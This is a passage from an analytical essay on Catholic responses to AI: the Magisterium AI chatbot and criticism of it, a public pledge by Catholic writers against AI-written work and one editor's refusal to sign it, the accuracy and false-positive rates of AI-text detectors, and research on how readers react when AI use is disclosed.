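This makes Weigel's column in Catholic World Report somewhat relevant, although despite its title it is not about using chatbots to spread the faith. Weigel wants Catholics to persuade the people who build AI that human beings are creatures of God, not "bipedal algorithms". He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he gave up the idea of human uniqueness once he realised intelligence could be simulated, a belief that a Catholic database does not change.

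### New Polity's objection to the form

New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI* is a long, teasing reply to a lecture that Sanders gave in London in December 2025. The writer calls himself Marc and is almost certainly Marc Barnes, the magazine's editor. Barnes accepts that the chatbot's content may be excellent. He says that language models aren't evil but chatbots are, because their design draws people into an irrational act, "conversing with a thing that cannot converse."

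He argues that knowing the chatbot is a machine doesn't help, because human acts have an objective reality whatever people think of them. He compares the user to an Israelite who bows to the golden calf while insisting he knows it is only a statue.

The comparison fits some users better than others. Unlike bowing to a statue at a festival, which is a recognised act of worship, typing a question into a box is not a recognised way of addressing a person, since people have done it with search engines for decades. A canon lawyer who enters "minister of ordination" and reads the references is looking something up, and it would be strange to accuse her of irrational conversation. A man who tells the chatbot about his marriage and thanks it for listening is much closer to what Barnes describes.

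Barnes is right that Magisterium AI has encouraged the second kind of use. It opened with "Good morning!" and an offer to help him accomplish something. When he asked what God wanted from his life, the answer included a wish for peace in responding to God's call, although no person was wishing him anything. Longbeard could remove these phrases, and Spitzer's promise about MagisAI suggests that Spitzer would approve. Barnes would not be satisfied, because an impersonal answer would still not come from a person.

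He also objects that a language model gives even correct answers only "probably", and compares it to a die that is still a die even if it always lands on six. This objection is weak because a volunteer catechist also gets the Trinity right only some of the time, as Sanders points out, and Catholics don't think the doctrine becomes less certain when she explains it. The important difference between her and the model is that she can believe what she teaches.

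Barnes's best argument is that catechesis, or instruction in the faith, is a form of witness. The apostles reported what they had seen and heard, and later Christians have passed it on as their own belief. When Magisterium AI produces a correct sentence about the resurrection, no believer is testifying to it.

Sanders can reply that people take responsibility for the documents his software cites, and that it only directs users to them. He calls it an "off-ramp" that leads people away from the screen towards parishes, sacraments and the *Catechism*. But software could direct people to documents by displaying the passages it finds, without composing anything. That would answer much of Barnes's objection, though beginners would have to read difficult texts without help.

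The figures Ang reports are consistent with Magisterium AI working as an off-ramp. About 510,000 people had used it by April 2025, averaging roughly four prompts each, so most can't have spent long talking to it. The figures don't show whether those people then went to Mass, turned to ChatGPT or lost interest.

Barnes also doubts that a Catholic chatbot will do better than earlier Catholic media, because religious practice in the West has declined even as Catholics produced their own newspapers, radio, television and websites. He admits that these may have slowed the decline. His experience in Steubenville is more persuasive. Many of his neighbours there have no smartphone or social media and don't miss them, because they have friends, feast days and parish gatherings. But Sanders wants to reach lonely people with questions about God, and most of them don't live in such a place.

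### A question at two in the morning

A man whose father has just died in hospital before a priest could anoint him might ask Magisterium AI at two in the morning whether his father is lost. A good answer would be that the Church does not teach that people who die unanointed are lost, that it entrusts the dead to God's mercy, and that he can pray for his father and have a Mass offered for him. Barnes's argument gives no good reason to withhold this answer, which is true and which he may badly need before morning.

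He probably also wants someone to be sorry that his father is dead. The chatbot can't be sorry, and if it expressed sympathy, that would be the false affection that Sanders himself lists among AI's dangers. The best response would be short and would suggest that he ask the hospital for its chaplain. Abadal worries that people under stress will turn to a chatbot because it is much easier than arranging to see a priest. Her concern applies less at two in the morning, when he can't easily see one, than it would the following afternoon.

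Fr. Michael Baggot's experience offers some support for Sanders here. He told McLellan (2024), in *Catholic chat bot*, that he had taken his questions about the faith to the internet and that online resources had been instrumental in bringing him to baptism. He now sits on Magisterium AI's scholarly advisory board, as WNYC noted. But he converted some 20 years before the McLellan interview, so the resources that helped him came from human authors. His experience shows that online resources can help bring someone into the Church, but not that a chatbot would have done as well.

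### An answer in a catechist's lesson

The app's page also offers help with drafting homilies, lesson plans and study guides. A volunteer catechist with little time or training might copy an answer about deacons from Magisterium AI into a handout for her confirmation class. If the answer resembles the one the columnist received, she will teach her students that the Church has definitively settled a question it has left open.

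The shortage of catechists is a poor excuse here, because the class has one. Yet in an earlier interview that Ang quotes, Sanders described teachers of the faith as the main audience for Magisterium AI. His argument about people with no one to ask is therefore weakest for his original main audience. He could instead rely on his claim that the system knows Church teaching far better than the average layperson. That is plausible, but he gives no figures for it, and a catechist would still need to know enough to recognise and correct the system's mistakes.

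Checking takes less time than she might fear. If she opened the references, she would find journal articles, and she could look up deacons in the *Catechism* instead. Horn describes a Catholic commentator who had an AI tool summarise a news report about a bishop-elect accused of misconduct with a minor, and didn't check the result. The tool named the wrong man, and the commentator repeated the accusation on his channel and had to apologise.

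The class could learn little from even a correct handout if the catechist only read it aloud. A teenager might ask why women can't be deacons, and the catechist would have nothing to add. If she used the chatbot's answer to prepare, read the references and then explained the subject in her own words, the class would still have a teacher who could tell them what she believed. Under the pledge, using the chatbot this way would count as assistance. A signatory who published the lesson would also have to corroborate it, although a handout for 12 students may not count as published work.

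A reviewer on the app's page uses Magisterium AI in both ways. His wife isn't Catholic and often asks him about the faith. He used to search through books for answers and now finds them in seconds, which gives him something to discuss with her. He also finds writing difficult, so he has the app write prayers for particular needs, and he says he would be lost without it. That dependence is hard to reconcile with Sanders's description of an off-ramp.

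## Promising in public, refusing, and checking who keeps the promise

A writer can follow every rule in the pledge without signing it. She can write her own columns and check what a chatbot tells her without telling her readers, but Mirus and Clark want her to sign as well. In his note for Catholic Culture, Mirus writes that signatories "practice transparency in their own work" by committing publicly, and that they set a standard for other Catholics.

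### What a signature adds

House policies are a poor way to tell readers what to expect. Crisis Magazine, for example, puts its AI rule on a page for people who want to submit articles, and most readers have no reason to look there. A house policy also covers only one magazine. A freelance columnist may write for one editor who forbids AI drafts and another who has never thought about them, and her readers can't tell how she works in either place. If she signs the pledge, her promise covers everything she publishes.

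The common standard probably matters more to editors than to readers. An editor who pays people to write may worry that a competitor is filling its pages with chatbot text for almost nothing. She will find it easier to keep paying if she knows other Catholic publications have made the same promise. This only works if they all understand the promise the same way.

A signature also puts the writer's reputation at stake. Suppose a columnist privately resolves never to let AI write for her, but lets it write a column in a busy week. Readers who find out may be disappointed, and if she had signed the pledge, they could also accuse her of breaking her word. Signing therefore gives her an extra reason to keep the promise, as long as she thinks somebody might find out.

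### Why Sammons declined

Mirus invited Sammons to sign the pledge, but Sammons declined after thinking it over. He still called the motives behind it good, supported its spirit, and pointed out that Crisis had been among the first Catholic media organisations to adopt an AI policy.

Sammons disagreed with some of the wording, including the breadth of the claim about harm and the duty to corroborate research. But the first reason he gave was an aversion to signing pledges that is unrelated to AI. He inherited it from his father, a public figure who was often asked to sign pledges and refused them all as a matter of policy. Sammons is particular about how he expresses his views, and an open pledge expresses its creator's thoughts "in his words and with his emphases".

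This objection is a little awkward for Mirus and Clark, who want people to think for themselves and find their own words, but ask them to show it by signing a text that others wrote. They can answer that signing a statement is different from claiming to have written it, just as couples mean their wedding vows without having written them. But couples usually agree with all their vows, and someone who accepts most of the pledge but not all of it can't show that by signing.

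Sammons dislikes public pledges in general, so he might well have declined this one even if he had agreed with it completely. His disagreements with particular clauses are better evidence of a problem with the text than his refusal is, because Mirus and Clark could resolve them by rewriting those clauses.

The refusal makes the list of signatories less informative. A reader who doesn't find Crisis on it might conclude that Crisis publishes AI articles, which is false. Readers can learn less from a missing name as more editors who sympathize with the pledge decline to sign it.

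On the other hand, Sammons's article did much of what his signature would have done. He told readers under his own name that Crisis doesn't publish AI-generated articles and does everything it can to prevent it. If a chatbot's essay appeared in the magazine, readers could quote that back to him. By not signing, he kept the freedom to change his magazine's rule without departing from a shared standard.

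One refusal can't show how Catholic editors in general feel about the pledge. Nobody else Mirus invited seems to have explained a refusal in print, but people usually decline such invitations quietly, and Mirus doesn't give the number of invitations in his note. Mirus and Clark could have answered Sammons when they discussed the pledge on Catholic Culture's podcast six days after his article, but the episode's notes don't mention him.

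### If a signatory breaks the promise

Neither Mirus's note nor the clauses Sammons quotes include a way to check whether signatories keep the pledge, or a penalty for breaking it. Catholic Culture keeps the list of signatories and takes applications to join it, so it could presumably turn someone down or remove a name. But the note doesn't explain how a reader could complain about a signatory, or how the signatory could reply.

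The pledge therefore seems to rely on honour, and some evidence on signed promises not to use AI is discouraging. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Since 2023, applicants had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, an AI detector classified at least one of the five essays as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants. The detector flagged virtually no essays from the years before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of that figure.

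The applicants had to sign in order to apply, they could benefit from a better essay, and the university did not screen their essays for AI. Catholic writers who sign the pledge do so voluntarily and in front of their readers, so they probably break their word much less often. Still, the study suggests that a signature alone does little when people gain by ignoring it and don't expect anyone to check.

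A reader might discover a breach by looking up a quotation and finding that the saint never wrote it, or by noticing that an article ends with a chatbot's offer to shorten it. A colleague might also reveal the breach. Otherwise people would have to judge by style, which is unreliable. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to identify which essays AI had written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more machine-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

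Some breaches would leave no trace. If a columnist prints a correct date that she got from a chatbot, nobody can tell from the column whether she checked it.

### How AI detectors work

Crisis checks every submission with an AI detector and treats the result as "a significant factor" in deciding whether to publish. A detector scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text, and flags the text if the score passes a chosen threshold.

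Detectors calculate the score in different ways. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three of them in 2026, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies across the text. Language models tend to choose likely words. After "the bishop closed the school because of falling", a model will probably write "enrolment", while a columnist who has visited the building might write "plaster". Pangram is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Its developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it further on those.

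A detector produces a false positive when it flags a human text as AI, and a false negative when it misses an AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, explain that raising the detector's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. They suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false positives it can tolerate, such as 1%, and then set the threshold to stay below it.

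One study tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs and novels. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 published writers, all from before ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a standard collection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a University of Notre Dame study by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, included 306 abstracts of scholarly articles from 2013 to 2015. The table gives the share of these human texts that each detector wrongly flagged.

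| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas (range across six genres) | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | not tested |

These are good results, though a detector can make no mistakes in a small test by luck. One that wrongly flags 1% of human texts has about a 13% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200. It has less than a 1% chance of flagging none of Epoch AI's 495, so that test is stronger evidence. Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which favours the detectors.

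Some detectors wrongly flag human writing far more often than others. Jabarian and Imas also tried an older, free detector based on the RoBERTa model, which wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. Even Originality.ai, a commercial product, wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's test. Crisis's policy doesn't name the detector it uses.

Detectors are worse at catching people who try to avoid them. Epoch AI found that Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai caught nearly every AI text that came from a simple request. When the researchers showed a model five passages by a real author and asked for something new in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. On blog posts, the genre closest to a Catholic opinion column, the figures were 4%, 6% and 19%. A columnist who wanted to cheat could use years of her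 own columns as examples.

Programs called humanizers rewrite AI text so that detectors won't recognise it. When Karr and colleagues put AI rewrites through one, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of the results. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that a different humanizer hardly affected Pangram. Both findings may be right, since the developers of detectors and humanizers keep responding to each other.

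### What an editor can conclude from a flag

Even a low false-positive rate can produce a good number of false accusations when most submissions are honest. Suppose a magazine editor receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them written by AI. Her detector catches 95 of those, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human articles. She then has 104 flagged submissions, 9 of which were written by humans.

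| AI-written articles in 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 10 | about 34% |

At a 5% rate, 45 of her 140 flags are wrong, so nearly a third of the writers she suspects are innocent. The last row shows what happens if the magazine's policy deters most people who would send AI articles. The detector works as well as it did in the first row, but a third of its flags are wrong because so few of the articles are written by AI.

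Crisis's policy allows writers to clean up and tighten their articles with AI, but a detector may flag an article because of that help. Karr and colleagues had a Google model rewrite abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers asked for a general rewrite, so an article in which AI had only corrected the grammar might be less likely to be flagged. But a contributor who follows Crisis's rules could easily get a worse score than one who has a chatbot write everything and then uses a humanizer.

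In the study, Pangram flagged 27% of unaltered theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but only 2% of unaltered chemistry abstracts from the same years. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but it seems more likely that some of the recent theology authors had help from AI than that the detectors are biased against theological writing. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians also used long words. Nobody has confirmed that the recent authors used AI.

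An article that is partly AI-written is harder still to judge. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram rated a published article as 93% human although it openly included passages by ChatGPT, some of which Pangram confidently labelled as human. In other trials, Pangram gave unchanged sentences a different verdict when the text around them changed. These few trials don't measure Pangram's error rate, but they are a good reason not to accuse someone over a single highlighted paragraph.

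An editor could check an article with a second detector. Russell and colleagues, who studied AI in American newspapers, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human-written. When both detectors flag an article, the evidence of AI use is stronger, but both may have flagged it because of the same permitted editing.

An editor should treat a flag only as a reason to ask questions. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and any AI use the author has disclosed, and asking the author to explain the work. A columnist who wrote her own article can usually say why she dropped an argument or where she found a story. If a columnist can't, the editor learns more from that than from the score.

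How sure someone needs to be that a text is AI-generated also depends on what they plan to do about it. If an editor wrongly rejects an essay, the writer can send it elsewhere. But a signatory wrongly accused of breaking the pledge may never fully clear her name, and the accusation is more damaging because the pledge's force comes from its signatories' reputations. Any reader can make such an accusation after running a published column through a detector.

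### Do readers reward honesty?

The pledge asks signatories to be honest about their use of AI, and there is evidence that readers will trust them less for it. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants to test how people react when someone discloses using AI at work. Trust fell in every experiment, Ober (2025) reported for the University of Arizona in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

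Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) similarly found an "AI penalty" for messages that people wrote with AI's help as well as for messages that AI wrote alone. A signatory who admits to some harmless help may therefore be trusted less than a colleague who keeps quiet about it.

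But the colleague takes a risk. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found a similar pattern. People who knew from the start that AI had created a public health message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it, but they thought no worse of the institution. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source substantially less. Those who weren't told did not suspect AI, so an institution could easily be tempted to say nothing.

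The effect may be weaker for news. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short articles on politics and lifestyle that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no notice about AI. Then one group saw a one-line notice on each article, and the other saw a paragraph that described what AI had done, mentioned a human review and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers recruited 40 people and excluded six who had missed or not read a notice.

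Average trust in the fictional news outlet was 9.9 out of 15 with no notice, 10.3 with the short notice and 9.9 with the long one. Trust in individual articles fell only for lifestyle pieces with the long notice. Willingness to subscribe fell more clearly. Readers would have subscribed after 50% of sessions with no notice, 44% with the short notice and 28% with the long one. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the long notice.

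With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance. The order of the sessions may also have mattered, since everyone first read the articles without a notice. Still, the study suggests that Catholic editors could print a one-line notice with the article and link to the details, as several participants proposed.

Religious readers may react more strongly. Mind Matters (2023) quotes a study of robot preachers in a Buddhist and a Taoist temple, in which worshippers found the robots less credible than human preachers and gave less credence to the institutions that used them. In the Taoist temple, in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned 239 visitors to hear a robot or a person. In their online experiment, described by PsyPost, 300 people read part of a sermon and were told that either an AI program or a human preacher had written it. The supposed AI author was again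 less credible, although Mind Matters notes that the AI sermon came close to the human one on engagement. The researchers think that people want a religious teacher to have a mind, which is close to Mirus and Clark's view.

These experiments suggest that Catholic publications could gain from being able to promise human writing truthfully. They don't prove that machine writing is inherently harmful, because people can distrust something harmless. They also can't show how much readers would value the pledge itself, because they tested admissions of AI use, not promises to avoid it.

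### A label for human-written books

One participant in Prajod and colleagues' study suggested labelling articles written without AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began doing this for books in January 2025 with a mark called "Human Authored". An author registers a book and declares that a person wrote its text. The author may then print the mark on the cover, and readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild allows minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar.

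Like Mirus and Clark, the Guild relies largely on the author's word. But its question is easier to answer, because the mark is about who wrote the text of one finished book. Springer's Bible stories would not qualify, however openly he credited ChatGPT. The pledge forbids taking dates from a chatbot without checking them, but a biographer who did that for a few dates could presumably still use the mark if she wrote every sentence herself.

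Authors use the mark under a licence, so the Guild has legal grounds to act against someone who obtained it by lying. Catholic Culture has nothing so formal and hardly needs it for a list of names, but it could publish a short complaints procedure that sets out what evidence it requires to remove a name and gives the signatory a chance to answer. The evidence on detectors suggests that it should never remove a name because of a detector's flag alone.
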